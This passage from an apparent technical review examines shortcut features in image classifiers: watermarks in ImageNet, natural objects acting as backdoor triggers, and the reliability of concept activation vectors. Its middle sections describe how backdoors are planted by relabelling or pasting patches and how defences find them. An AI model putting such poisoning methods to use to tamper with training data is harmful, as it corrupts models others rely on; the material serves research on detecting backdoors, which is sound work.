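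The same applies to the units in the layer before the outputs. DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had at least several units with d above 0.95. If a watermark switches a unit off, the images that score high on that unit are the ones without watermarks. In that case, an analyst who assumed that a high d meant a watermark detector would flag the wrong images by choosing the top-scoring ones.

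Bykov, Müller and Höhne also tested the effect of reusing such a network for another task. They kept the earlier layers of a DenseNet-161 fixed and trained a new output layer on 256 different object classes. Some of the new outputs became sensitive to Chinese characters. This sensitivity fell significantly when the researchers left out the most sensitive 0.5 per cent of the old units and retrained the output layer, so the new outputs had been using those units.

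Inserting characters into images shows what a unit can respond to, but not why an unedited image scores high. To investigate this, Bykov and colleagues searched a million ImageNet training images for those that most activated unit 154 and its neighbours. Some of the images they found had Chinese watermarks, so at least some of the high scores were correct detections of an artifact that ImageNet doesn't label.

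The same watermarks can cause errors in the class outputs. Bykov and colleagues noticed that the "broom" and "safe" outputs of ResNet18 responded to some of the same pictures, although brooms and safes look nothing alike. The pictures had only a watermark in common. A watermarked picture of a broom that raises the "safe" output is a false alarm for someone using that output to detect safes, but not for someone using it to detect watermarks.

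### Clusters within ImageNet classes

Researchers have to know that watermarks might matter before they can test for them. Anders and colleagues looked for artifacts that nobody had thought of, using an extended version of spectral relevance analysis, which works on one class at a time.

1. For each image, trace the class output back through the network to find how much each pixel contributed. This gives a relevance map.
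2. Connect each map to the maps most similar to it, and use these connections to divide the images into clusters.
3. Measure how well the clusters separate, by comparing the spread between them with the spread within them.
4. Inspect the images in the clusters that stand apart.

The method groups images by the reasons for the network's output, not by any detector's score. A visible watermark that doesn't contribute to the class output shouldn't form a cluster, even if some unit responds strongly to it. The results are therefore better evidence of what the classifier uses than of which clean images would score high on a particular CAV.

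Anders and colleagues applied it to a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. Every image in one cluster of garbage trucks had the same watermark, and the maps showed that it contributed strongly to the output. The carton images had two kinds of watermark, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters in the bottom right corner. The Latin one also appeared in other classes. A cluster of mountain bike images had a distinctive grey border and a watermark. None of these artifacts were labelled in the images.

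One cluster of laptop images repeated almost the same picture, a computer-generated laptop on a white background, always at the same angle but with a different pattern on the lid. An analyst has no single object to cover here, because the angle, background and drawing style all repeat together. In a cluster of stole images, the garment was on a mannequin and the network relied on the mannequin's head. This is closer to the case where the scene usually accompanies the concept, because shops often display clothes on mannequins.

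The swimming trunks example shows that an automatic ranking can mislead. The two clusters that contributed most to the separation consisted of similar but valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained male upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't be used to identify them. Anyone who assumed the top cluster was the artifact and removed it would have deleted valid pictures and left the shortcut in place.

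Anders and colleagues also checked whether the separation score can identify the classes worth inspecting. They inspected the 20 ImageNet classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and judged for themselves whether each had an artifact. Among the 20 highest, the score was good at ranking classes with a suspected artifact above the others, so a high score is a useful reason to inspect a class. In the other two groups it did little better than chance. Even some classes with very low scores had a suspected artifact, so a low score doesn't rule one out.

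In the coloured-digit experiment, where the artifact was known, the separation score also did not track how often the artifact caused errors. The network trained with some coloured 8s tended to classify other coloured digits as 8, but the separation score for that class was close to zero. For the digit 1, the clusters separated well even though the colour caused comparatively few errors.

### Why the top images mislead

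People often decide what a unit detects by looking at the images that activate it most. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, did this for unit 341 of a modified DenseNet-121. They had replaced the network's dot products with an operation that gives a smaller output when the input and the weights point in different directions, which makes it easier to show which pixels produced each activation. They inspected the 500 images that activated the unit most by hand and found that it consistently responded to text in the scene or laid over it.

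Only a fraction of the 1,000 ImageNet classes appeared among these 500 images. Some classes would be missing by chance, since 500 images drawn at random from equally common classes would cover only about 394 of them. But the most frequent class in such a draw would have only about four images, and the distribution that Böhle and colleagues plotted is much more uneven. They conclude that watermarks carry a lot of information about the class.

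The distribution may also be uneven because some objects have writing on them. Many book jackets would rank near the top for a unit that responds to all text, even if no picture had a watermark. To separate these explanations, one could count the pictures with writing on the object and those with text laid over the photograph, and see whether the second group alone is concentrated in a few classes. Finding out whether the classifier uses the text would also require covering it and measuring the class output.

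A larger problem is that we can learn little about the rest of the images from the top ones. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.94 for watermarks, as unit 154 did, and that 200 out of 100,000 photographs have one. This share is realistic, since Bykov and colleagues found watermarks in two of the 1,000 photographs they started their test with, and left those two out. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the ranking looks like this.

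| Rank by score | Pictures | With a watermark | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 11–100 | 90 | 25 | 28% |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 56 | 6% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 76 | 0.8% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 90,000 | 36 | 0.04% |

Over 90 per cent of this detector's top 1,000 pictures have no watermark, and more than half of all watermarked pictures rank below 1,000. Someone who looked only at the first ten pictures would still reasonably call it a watermark detector. The exact numbers depend on the shape of the curves, but when an artifact is rare, the share of pictures that contain it can drop quickly after the top ranks.

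The top images can also be unrepresentative. In the ImageNet validation set, the picture with the highest "Siberian husky" output came from the class "dogsled", and Bykov and colleagues found that pictures with several dogs gave extremely high values. Someone who saw only that picture might think the output detects sleds. Sled dogs may well be huskies, so the high output may not be a false alarm despite the picture's label.

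If a collection has no images of the concept a unit detects, all the top-ranked images are false alarms. Bykov and colleagues give the example of a CLIP unit that appears to detect things related to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no such pictures, so the ImageNet images that rank highest show only what else activates the unit. The same can happen when an analyst looks for a trigger's natural counterparts in a collection that doesn't contain the trigger.

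To get a more varied selection, Bykov and colleagues divided the images into blocks and took the highest-scoring image from each. With 100 blocks of 500 images, this gives 100 images instead of one, but half of them can be expected to rank in the top 0.14 per cent of the whole collection. With blocks of 50, that figure rises to about 1.4 per cent. These smaller blocks gave the best agreement with measures of how similar the class names are in meaning.

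An analyst can learn more by sampling across quantiles, which means dividing the full ranking into bands, like those in the table, and inspecting a random selection from each, preferably without seeing the scores. Fifty images from ranks 101 to 1,000 would include about three with a watermark and 47 without. Those 47 are the most useful for testing the other explanations, because they score unusually high but would never appear in the top ten. Multiplying the share of watermarked images in each band by the band's size gives an estimate of how many the detector would catch or miss at any threshold.

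A small sample is still weak evidence about the lowest bands. In this example, 50 pictures from the bottom 90,000 would probably contain no watermark, yet that result would be compatible with a true share of nearly 6 per cent, or more than 5,000 pictures. Inspecting more pictures helps, but inserting the artifact into low-scoring pictures is a quicker way to find out when the detector fails to respond.

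### Spurious features in a vision transformer

The watermark findings from 2022 and 2023 mostly concern older convolutional networks. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) looked for shortcuts in vision transformers without a person first suggesting what those shortcuts might be.

Chen, Li and Peng trained a second model to reproduce part of the computation in each of the transformer's layers, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. The second model's weights show how strongly each feature tends to influence features in later layers, whatever the image. To look for shortcuts in a class, they picked the feature with the most influence on the class output. They then collected pictures of the class from ImageNet and two other datasets, and measured how often each of the other features was active at the same time as the one they had picked.

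| Weight on the class's main feature | Often active with it | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Causal |
| High | No | Spurious |
| Low | Yes | Does not help to tell classes apart |

In a ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, this method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Researchers had already found both shortcuts by other means. The agreement is encouraging, but two classes are too few to show how many of the features flagged across all 1,000 classes are real shortcuts.

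Chen, Li and Peng did test the weights more broadly. For each of 50 random classes, they fixed the ten features with the highest weights at their average values. The ViT's accuracy fell from 70 to 44 per cent, but only to 66 per cent when they did the same to random features. The high-weight features therefore matter to the predictions, but this doesn't show that the method sorts them correctly into causal and spurious.

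The sorting may be unreliable. A shortcut that is nearly always present would count as causal, because its feature would be active in most pictures of the class. Male upper bodies, for example, might count as a cause of swimming trunks. The researchers also note that unrelated features that are rarely active together can have large weights between them. They reduce this problem by multiplying each weight by how often the two features are active together across the whole dataset, but a very large weight could remain large enough to look like a shortcut.

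Chen, Li and Peng decide what each feature represents by viewing the images that activate it most, so a name such as "graffiti" describes those images but may not fit images that activate the feature less strongly.

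## Natural objects that act as triggers

Graffiti that makes a network more likely to classify an image as a freight car works much like a backdoor trigger, although no attacker planted it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the training data alone can't show whether a feature was planted or occurs naturally. If they are right, a detector for a trigger may be correct when it responds to an unedited picture.

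### Is a trigger just another feature?

Their argument has four premises.

1. A feature is any yes/no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears.
2. Every trigger defines a feature, which is present in images with the trigger and absent from the rest. The attack works because the network learns that this feature predicts a label.
3. Ordinary datasets also contain features that occur in few images and predict a label.
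4. Nobody has a good formal description of how image datasets are distributed, so a defender can't rule out that a suspicious feature occurs naturally.

It follows that a defender who wants to find triggers has to assume something about the data or about the attack.

Khaddaj and colleagues support the third premise with two examples from ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then biased towards predicting "cat" when a hat appeared in pictures of other classes. A defender inspecting the altered pictures would find only correctly labelled cats with hats.

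In the other example, Khaddaj and colleagues did not change the training data. Many pictures in the "tennis ball" class show a small yellow ball, and when they added one to a picture of a fish, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". This shows that a natural feature can act as a trigger, but they show only one picture and give no success rate. Their blog post of the same title, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, describes a small yellow circle as a reliable trigger for images from other classes, also without a number. The error is also mild, since "tennis ball" is a reasonable answer for a picture with a tennis ball in it.

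The argument is weaker for attacks that use false labels. Anyone who looked at the training images that Gu and colleagues altered would see stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. This check assumes that labels should match the pictures, which few people would dispute. It doesn't help with the hats, because those labels are correct. The argument is therefore most convincing for artifacts in correctly labelled images, where the outlier score from *Spectral Signatures* also did little better than chance.

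Khaddaj and colleagues point out that existing defences make assumptions. Activation clustering and *Spectral Signatures* assume that poisoned and clean images have separable activations. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned images doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defender relies on can design a trigger that violates it.

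### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, based on what makes a backdoor useful to an attacker. They measure how much one more training image with a feature helps the network with other images that have it. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains exactly k such images, not counting the image being tested. The margin is the network's output for the image's given label minus its highest output for any other label. The strength of the feature is

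s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The strength at k = 20 is 0.1 if the average margin rises from 1.0 with 20 red squares in the training set to 1.1 with 21. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps the classifier a lot on other pictures of that breed, but one more picture with grass in it hardly matters.

To see how a trigger behaves, researchers added a red square to 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled them, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. Networks trained on more images with the square had larger margins on other images with the square. Their margins on clean images didn't change.

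Suppose the trigger occurs in p images and each network trains on a share α of the data, so that it sees about αp of them. The assumption is that, for every other feature that occurs in p images,

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for some positive δ. Khaddaj and colleagues justify it by noting that a successful backdoor has to raise the margin from a low value, with no triggered images, to a high one with all p. The margin must therefore rise steeply somewhere, but not necessarily at αp.

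Measuring the strength of every possible feature directly would be hopeless, so they use datamodels. A datamodel gives every training image a weight, chosen so that adding up the weights of the images in a training set predicts the margin on one particular image. For each image with the feature, one takes

(average weight of training images with the feature) − (average weight of training images without it)

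The average of these differences approximates the feature's strength, so images with a strong trigger form a group whose members greatly improve the network's performance on one another. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if δ is large enough compared with the datamodels' error, the triggered images are the group of size p with the highest total. Finding that group exactly would take too long, and the defender doesn't know p, so Khaddaj and colleagues try ten group sizes. For each size, they improve 1,000 random groups by swapping images in and out, and they give a high score to images that often end up in the final groups.

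The researchers tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, first checking the assumption using the true list of triggered images. The estimated strength separated triggered from clean images with an AUC of 0.970 to 0.999 in seven attacks, but only 0.609 in the eighth, where 5 per cent of the images had the trigger. Networks trained on half the data had already learned that trigger so well that another example made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero, although the attack worked on 96 per cent of images. When they trained the networks on 30 per cent of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.993.

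Without the list of triggered images, which a real defender wouldn't have, the search gave AUCs of 0.744 to 0.955. This was still enough to stop the attacks when the researchers removed the top-scoring 10 per cent of images, or 20 per cent in the eighth case, and retrained. Success rates fell from between 16 and 99 per cent to between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. *Spectral Signatures*, which had near-perfect results in 2018, left three of the four relabelling attacks with success rates above 70 per cent. But an earlier defence, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better than the new method on six of the eight attacks.

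The method finds strong features, whether or not an attacker planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would also make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. That is fair if the aim is to remove shortcuts, but not if it is to find tampering. On untampered data, removing the top 10 per cent would still discard thousands of images, perhaps including the rare dog breed. The eight attacks also used artificial patterns, such as a black pixel or square, so they don't show how the method would rank a hat or a tennis ball. The method also needs a lot of computation, since each experiment required 100,000 small networks and about a day on 16 graphics processors.

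### Triggers in normally trained networks

The tennis ball was a trigger that the researchers could guess from the class name. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched more systematically. They downloaded 56 networks that had been through ordinary training: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two that analyse computer programs. To find a patch that works as a trigger, they change each image x to

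x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

where the mask m determines how much of each pixel to replace and δ is the replacement pattern. An optimiser adjusts both until the network assigns images from many classes to one target class, with a penalty that keeps the mask small. Other versions of the search look for overlays, distortions and changes of colour or style. Tao and colleagues counted a result only if the change was no larger than in the corresponding planted attack.

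They found 315 such natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. Scanners designed for planted triggers found at most 65. In one VGG16, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1 per cent of the picture, caused the network to classify 94 per cent of the ImageNet validation images as the target class. Across 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the average success rate was 88 per cent for patches, 68 per cent for colour filters and 32 per cent for slight warping. These averages overstate the typical success rate because each network's figure is the best over several target classes.

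The total of 315 also depends on a loose definition. In principle, a person should still see the original class after the change, but Tao and colleagues replaced this condition with a limit on a measured distance. One kind of trigger fills half the picture with part of another image, such as an airplane. It worked almost every time, which they acknowledge isn't surprising.

The training data seem to be the main cause of such triggers. Tao and colleagues constructed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks, then tried them on others with different architectures. Most of the triggers worked on over 70 per cent of images, and the weaker ones on about half. The networks had probably learned similar features from the same pictures, since an accident in one network's weights wouldn't affect the others. But most of these triggers are optimiser-generated patterns rather than objects. An ordinary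 photograph is unlikely to contain one, so they don't explain why a particular clean image scores high.

Tao and colleagues also found that activation clustering could not detect images with natural triggers. Their explanation is that these triggers use features the network also relies on for ordinary images, while a planted patch introduces something new. Natural triggers may therefore lack the clear gap in activations that planted patches often produce, even if both are features in the sense of Khaddaj and colleagues.

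Natural triggers can also cause false alarms about whole networks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) raises the concern that a scanner could mistake a clean network's natural weaknesses for a backdoor. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened often. In such a case, the scanner may have found a pattern that does control the network's output, and its only error may be classifying that pattern as planted.

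### Forks, chairs and a smiley face

Attackers can also turn ordinary objects into triggers by changing only the images' labels. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) notes that existing attacks of this kind tend to reduce accuracy on clean images more as the share of poisoned data grows.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted natural-object triggers in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet to test how well people could find them. They used an existing detector to find photographs that contained the object and relabelled about one in every 1,500 training images, changing the label of photographs with forks to "cicada", for example. They also planted patch triggers by pasting a small picture, with varying colours and blurred edges, at a random place in one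 of every 3,000 training images. For style triggers, they redrew the whole image in a texture such as elephant skin. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Four of the natural triggers were kept secret for a contest described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The table shows how often each trigger produced the planted class on validation images.

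| Kind of trigger | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Pasted patch | smiley 95.8%, clownfish 93.3%, green star 98.0%, strawberry 92.0% |
| Style of the whole image | jaguar 98.1%, elephant skin 100%, jellybeans 96.0%, wood grain 82.0% |
| Natural object | fork 30.8%, apple 38.7%, sandwich 37.2%, donut 42.8% |
| Natural object, secret until 2024 | spoon 24.2%, carrot 32.2%, chair 17.6%, potted plant 40.0% |

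Even the chair did far better than chance, since its target, "coho salmon", is one of 1,000 classes. But all the natural objects were much weaker triggers than the patches. Each natural trigger had about twice as many relabelled images as a patch had altered ones, so a shortage of examples can't be the reason. Whether the trigger depicts something natural doesn't seem to matter either, because the pasted clownfish and strawberry worked on over 90 per cent of images.

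A more likely reason is that patch triggers vary less in appearance than natural ones. Apart from changes in colour and noise, a patch is the same picture every time and always covers about 8 per cent of the image. A real fork may be tiny, seen from the side or half hidden under a napkin, and some forks may be too hard for the network to recognise.

Inconsistent labels may also weaken the association. Casper and colleagues set the detector's threshold to relabel a certain number of photographs, so fork pictures that scored below it presumably kept their true labels. Suppose 850 fork pictures were relabelled "cicada" and another 1,000 kept labels such as "plate". Even for a network that recognised every fork, a fork would then predict the label "cicada" only 46 per cent of the time. If the detector also relabelled some pictures without a fork, the association would be weaker still.

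Finally, natural objects tend to appear in familiar surroundings. Casper and colleagues point out that any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food. In a picture of a dinner table, the planted association has to compete with those the network has learned for the plate and the food, whereas a smiley face isn't tied to any class. Casper and colleagues don't test these explanations separately. Pasting clear cut-out forks into street scenes would remove the food and make every fork visible, but the training labels would still be inconsistent. If the success rate stayed near 31 per cent, the labels would be the more likely cause.

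### Finding the trigger without being told

Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that generate or select images to show what pushes a network towards a given class. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images for all 12 triggers and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. According to the competition report, the best result was 49 per cent, and no tool was generally successful at revealing the style triggers.

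Casper and colleagues generated images for each of the ten units in the second-to-last layer that most increased the target class's output. People learned less from these than from images generated for the class output itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several units together, and that many of the chosen units respond to things unrelated to it. They also tried 16 methods that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. Even on images that contained a patch trigger, most did little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating it.

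The entrants in the 2024 competition were specialists and could use any method to identify the four secret objects. The five entries made 15 correct guesses out of 20. All five identified the spoon, and four identified the chair, which was the weakest trigger. Only three identified the potted plant, although it was the strongest.

One of the wrong guesses illustrates Khaddaj and colleagues' argument. The planted trigger was a potted plant, its target class was "punching bag", and one entrant guessed that the trigger was "boxing gloves". Boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so they may well push the network towards that class. In that case, the tool found a real trigger other than the planted one.

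Two entries named all four objects, and both used a clean network for comparison. TextCAVs uses CLIP to turn words into CAVs. It measures how sensitive each class is to each word, then ranks the words by how much more sensitive the altered network is than an ordinary one trained on ImageNet. Boxing gloves should rank low because both networks have learned to associate them with punching bags. The other entry, RFLA-Gen2, generates patches and also compares the two networks' predictions. With only five entries, the pattern could be a coincidence, but a clean network does provide outside information that the training data lack. However, someone who downloads a network may not have a clean version to compare it with.

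### A fork in an unedited photograph

A CAV trained to detect forks in this network might give a high score to an unedited photograph of a dinner table with a fork on it. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what the analyst is looking for, as with the unlabelled watermarks in ImageNet.

| The analyst is looking for | High score on the clean photograph with a fork |
|---|---|
| Pictures with a fork | Correct detection |
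| Pictures that someone has edited | False alarm |
| Pictures that the network misclassifies because of a fork | Correct only if the fork causes an error, which covering it can test |

An evaluation that treats every clean image as a negative example can therefore make a detector look worse than it is. For example, if a detector flags 500 clean photographs and 200 of them contain a fork, the evaluation counts 500 false alarms instead of 300. Checking which photographs the network classifies as "cicada" wouldn't identify all 200, because the fork trigger worked only 31 per cent of the time.

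When the trigger is a natural object, even the poisoned training images have unaltered pixels. A photograph of a fork gets the same score whether it is labeled "plate" or "cicada", because the score depends only on the picture. To find the poisoned examples, an analyst also has to check the labels.

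## How well a detector's score tracks its concept

A fork detector may give a photograph of a dinner table a high score because of the fork, the plate or the tablecloth. Ordinary test photographs are poor for telling which, because most of the forks in them lie on tables. Even a detector that had learned only tablecloths would do better than guessing on them. Measuring how much of the score comes from the fork requires tests of the detector itself.

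### Detectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested detectors in a late layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They took their images from Broden, the labelled collection that *Network Dissection* introduced, and used the 148 kinds of object that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1 per cent of the picture.

1. Train a filter CAV on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
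2. Run this CAV on more images without the object until it has wrongly flagged 50 of them.
3. Train a second CAV to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 images without the object.
4. Test both CAVs on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The second detector, called a false-positive CAV, is trained without any images labelled as containing the object. It still classified 74 per cent of the test images correctly on average, compared with 81 per cent for the first. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so it kept more than three quarters of the first detector's advantage over guessing. The two CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while standard CAVs for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

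An accuracy of 74 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned the object it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that standard CAVs rely heavily on spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the object but aren't necessary for it. This fits the false positives for "car", which showed roads and buildings, and those for "building", which showed sky. When the researchers subtracted from the car CAV the part it shared with its false-positive CAV, images generated to activate the resulting vector contained much less road and vegetation. But the false positives for "dog" seem to have had features of other living animals. Dogs also have fur and eyes, so a detector trained on other animals could find dogs by those features, without using the background.

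The similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret, because the second CAV was trained on images selected with the first. Suppose the activations of images without cars form a single bell-shaped cloud with covariance matrix Σ. Selecting the images that score high along the first CAV, v, shifts their average activations by a multiple of Σv. The best separating weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times this shift, so they point along v. With enough images, the second CAV would therefore point the same way as the first and be about as accurate, whether v captured cars perfectly or only roads.

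The experiment therefore shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a detector is aligned with its concept. It doesn't measure how misaligned any particular detector is, and both figures are averages over 148 concepts. To find out whether a car detector depends on roads, one has to test it on images of cars without roads.

### Three tests of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed three measures that don't rely on ordinary accuracy. To measure the first, hard accuracy, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the concept. A detector that depends on pasture to recognise horses should do badly on these images.

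The second measure, the segmentation score, is the share of the positive contributions to a detector's score that comes from the object. A CAV's score is a sum over all positions in the map plus an offset, and splitting the offset equally among the positions gives each one's contribution. If a car contributes 3, the road 1 and the sky −2, the segmentation score for the car is 3/4, because the sky's negative contribution is not counted.

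The third measure, augmentation robustness, tests whether a detector's score stays the same under changes that leave the concept in the picture. The researchers flipped each image, removed its colour, added noise or replaced its background. If Δ is the resulting change in activations and v has length one, the robustness is

R = 1 − average of |v·Δ| / ‖Δ‖

It is 1 if the change is always perpendicular to the CAV and 0 if it is always along it.

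They compared filter and pattern CAVs with two other kinds. Segmentation CAVs were trained to predict the object's outline at each position in the map, and mixed CAVs average a filter CAV and a segmentation CAV. They also trained a pooled version of each kind, which gives a channel the same weight at every position. The table shows averages for CAVs trained on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Its robustness figures are for new backgrounds.

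| Detector | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Filter, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Pattern, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
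| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

With new backgrounds, the standard filter was only 5 percentage points better than guessing. The pooled segmentation CAV did best, at 60.7 per cent, but on ordinary photographs it was 12 points worse than the pooled filter. The pooled mixed CAV looks like the best compromise because it matched the highest accuracy on ordinary photographs and beat both filters on the other measures. However, training it requires outlines of the object. Pooling needs no extra labels and improved the filter on every measure in the table.

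The drop in accuracy may exaggerate the detectors' dependence on backgrounds, partly because an object cut out and placed on another picture has unnatural edges, as pasted artifacts do. The detectors also kept the thresholds that suited ordinary photographs. If new backgrounds lowered every score by the same amount, accuracy would fall even though the images with the object still ranked above the rest. Reporting the AUC as well would show whether the ranking got worse.

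The segmentation scores, which look low, depend on the size of the objects. Evidence spread evenly over a picture would score 0.1 for an object that covers a tenth of it. Each position in a late layer also receives input from a wide area, so evidence from a car's wheel can appear beside the car. Segmentation CAVs have an advantage on this measure because they were trained on the same kind of outlines. The underlying maps are still useful for finding particular faults. In these maps, CAVs for "building" often respond to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps as a check for sky. Pooling made this less common but did not eliminate it.

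Robustness is the easiest of the three to misread, because it is informative only for detectors that also find the concept. A random direction in a layer with 100,000 activations detects nothing, but it is nearly perpendicular to any given change, so it would typically score about 0.997, higher than any CAV in the table. The two filters can be compared fairly because pooling raised both their accuracy and their robustness.

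The pattern CAVs had the lowest hard accuracy, segmentation scores and robustness, although Pahde and colleagues found that they matched the effect of inserted artifacts better than filters did. The results probably differ because of the images. Cars in Broden appear with roads, so a difference of means includes the effect of the roads, while a filter can learn to discount that effect if the training set has pictures of empty roads. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that if a feature appears in 99 out of 100 pictures of a concept, the one exception hardly changes the average. When they increased the training set from 10 to 250 images of each kind, the filter became more accurate, but the pattern did not.

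The detectors can still capture part of the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also ran TCAV with the dog CAVs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moving along the dog direction raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most other classes. But at several late layers, the dog breeds did not stand out from other classes. Detectors at late layers tend to be more accurate, so an analyst who chooses the layer with the best accuracy could end up with a poorly aligned CAV.

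### What changes when someone retrains a detector

So far, each concept has had a single CAV of each kind, but retraining with other images may produce a CAV that has a different direction and flags different clean images. *Network Dissection* has a similar problem with single units. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units twice, using a different set of photographs each time, and 60 of them got very different names. Unit 239 was labelled a pool table detector with one set and a horse detector with the other.

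The mildest change is to keep the concept images and draw new random images for comparison. *FastCAV* did this 30 times for each Broden concept, with 60 concept and 60 random images. It compared support vector machines with its own faster method, which uses a difference of means and so gives the same direction as a pattern CAV.

| Network | Accuracy, SVM | Accuracy, means | Cosine between retrained CAVs, SVM | Cosine between retrained CAVs, means |
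|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 93% | 95% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 87% | 89% | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 81% | 82% | 0.41 | 0.79 |

The accuracies were nearly the same, but the directions of the retrained support vector machines were much less similar. Some of this variation came from the optimiser's random steps.

If the activations of clean images varied equally and independently in every direction, the correlation between two detectors' scores would equal the cosine between their directions. Out of 10,000 images, the two detectors' top 100 would then have only about 9 images in common at a cosine of 0.40, and about 40 at 0.82. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the actual overlap could be much larger or smaller. Still, two detectors with the same name and accuracy may have different false alarms.

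The means also look more stable than they are, because the 30 CAVs share their concept images. Even if those images did not differ from random ones, two CAVs would have a cosine of about 0.5, because each would be the chance deviation of the same concept group minus that of a new random group. If concept images vary as much as random ones, giving each CAV new concept images as well would lower a measured cosine of 0.82 to about 0.63.

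Adding random images makes CAVs more consistent. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved for logistic regression, under some technical conditions, that the variance of a CAV eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. For a difference of means, the part that comes from the random images is

variance = (total variance of the random images' activations) / N

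so doubling N halves the variance, but halving the typical error takes four times as many images. They confirmed the trend with 10 to 300 random images on ResNet-50, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, training 50 CAVs at each size.

A consistent CAV can still be wrong. The proof keeps the concept images fixed while N grows, so the CAV settles on a direction that depends on those images. If all 50 pictures of cars show roads, using thousands of random images will make the car detector more repeatable, but it may still respond to roads.

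TCAV scores can stay unstable even when the CAV becomes stable, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of a sensitivity near zero. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, adding random images hardly reduced the variance of the TCAV score. Averaging the scores of several CAVs, each trained on a modest number of random images, worked better.

Changing the concept images as well has a much larger effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, and trained CAVs for 32 concepts separately on two labelled photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The average AUC was 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the average cosine between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.1. For "rock", the AUCs were 0.93 and 0.83, and the cosine was slightly negative. They suspect that differences between the collections caused the low cosines. For example, dogs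 appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images.

Two detectors can have a low cosine and still rank photographs the same way. For example, weights of (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, but if the second activation is almost constant across images, both detectors rank images by the first. Running both "rock" detectors on the same photographs and comparing the rankings would show whether they agree.

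The choice of negative examples also affects a CAV's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for medical features of skin lesions in a ResNet50 that classifies melanoma, using 70 images per concept and 30 random seeds. The CAVs were 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the negatives were random images, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which are likely artifacts, were more accurate than those for the medical features, at 80 to 90 per cent.

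Even careful sampling can't separate two concepts that always occur together. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements, their synthetic dataset. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs became slightly similar. When red and triangle always appeared together, the CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. Finding out which of the two concepts such a detector responds to would require a picture of a red circle.

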